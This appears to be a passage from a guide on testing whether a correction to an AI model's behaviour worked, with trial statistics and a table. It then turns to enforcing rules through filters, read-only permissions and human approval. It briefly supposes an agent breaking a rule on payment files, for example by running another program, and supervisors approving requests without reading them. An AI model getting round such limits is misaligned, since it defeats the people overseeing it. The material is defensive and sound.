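She can test whether a saved note works by starting a new chat with memory switched on, but to find out whether the assistant has changed for everyone, she needs an account that isn't connected to hers. She should also check her saved notes between trials, because the product might save something from one test chat and use it in the next.

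If the old failure rate is *p* and the correction has changed nothing, the chance of getting *n* clean trials in a row is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 20%, ten clean trials happen by chance about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), and fourteen about 4% of the time (0.8¹⁴). Researchers often use 5% as a cut-off, and fourteen is the smallest number of trials that gets below it. Rarer failures need many more trials:

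| Old failure rate | Clean trials needed to get below 5% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The chance that the correction worked depends on how often such corrections work, so fourteen clean trials alone don't make it 96%. Suppose half of such corrections fix the problem completely and the other half do nothing. After fourteen clean trials, the chance that hers did nothing is about 4%. If only one in ten works, the chance is about 28%, because many more useless corrections could be followed by fourteen clean trials by luck. A remark in a chat is less likely to work than a note she can see in the product's memory, so she should want more evidence before believing that the remark worked.

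The correction may also have worked only partly. If it cut the failure rate from 20% to 10%, she would have about a 23% chance of seeing no failures in 14 trials. Her estimate of 20% for the old rate comes from only four failures in 20 trials, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%.

A single failure doesn't prove that the correction was useless, either. At the old rate she would expect about three failures in fourteen trials, so seeing only one might be a sign of improvement. But she would see one or none about 20% of the time even if nothing had changed, so she would need more trials to tell whether the correction helped.

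Different wordings matter because a correction may work only for requests like the original. She might ask for a handout for patients with sore backs, or for advice to gardeners who lift heavy pots. To look for side effects, she could check whether the assistant still cites medical journals and hospital websites, or has become so cautious that it leaves out sources. If a side effect appears in one leaflet out of 20, there is a 49% chance that she won't see it in 14 trials.

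All this is too much work for one leaflet, and she would do better to check the sources each time. It makes more sense for a company that believes it has fixed a mistake and is therefore about to check thousands of documents less carefully. Software can run the trials and often judge the results. In the MemoSync experiment, the model that judged whether the agent had applied people's notes agreed with the researchers' verdicts on 97.5% of a sample of 200. A simple text search would be enough to detect a banned website.

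### Enforcing a rule outside the model

The text search could also enforce the ban. If software sends back every leaflet that contains the website's address, the address won't get through even when the model doesn't follow its instructions. A developer can also enforce a rule through permissions, which limit what an agent can do. The supervisor who wants her coding agents to leave the payment files alone could give them read-only access to those files.

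An agent that follows an instruction nearly every time can still be likely to break it eventually if it has many chances to. Suppose an agent follows the rule about payment files 99% of the time and has 200 independent opportunities to break it each week. The chance that it gets through the week without breaking the rule is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. At 99.9%, the chance is still only about 82%. These rates are invented, but they show why a rule that holds up in fourteen trials may not be safe enough for a live database.

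A rule is worth enforcing if breaking it even once would do serious damage, especially damage that nobody can undo, and if software can recognise a violation. Rules about deleting a database, sending a payment or emailing a customer list meet both conditions. "Avoid sources that are trying to sell something" doesn't meet the second, because somebody has to judge a source's purpose. The woman can block one address but has to state the wider rule as an instruction and keep checking the results. An instruction is usually enough for a rule about tone or style, because a mistake is easy to fix.

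A setting's name can make an instruction look like an enforced limit. MemoSync has a button labelled "Enforce this next run", which guarantees that the agent will receive a rule with its next task. This prevents the common problem of rules never reaching the model, but the agent can still break the rule. A supervisor can check whether a limit is enforced by asking if the agent would succeed if it tried to do what the rule forbids; if so, the rule is only an instruction.

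Enforced limits have their own gaps. The supplement seller could move to a new address that the search doesn't cover. An agent that can't edit the payment files directly might be able to run another program that can. A strict limit can also block legitimate work, such as a repair to the payment system. Developers should therefore test limits too. On a copy of the system, they should have an agent try the forbidden action in every way they can think of, then check that the agent can still do its normal work.

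Software can hold an action until a person approves it, which is useful when the action is too dangerous to allow automatically but too useful to forbid. This works only if the person reads the request. When nine developers used MemoSync in their own work for a week, some wanted to give simple instructions without having to confirm them. If an agent needs permission for every small edit, its supervisor may get used to clicking "approve" and also approve a request to delete the database without reading it.
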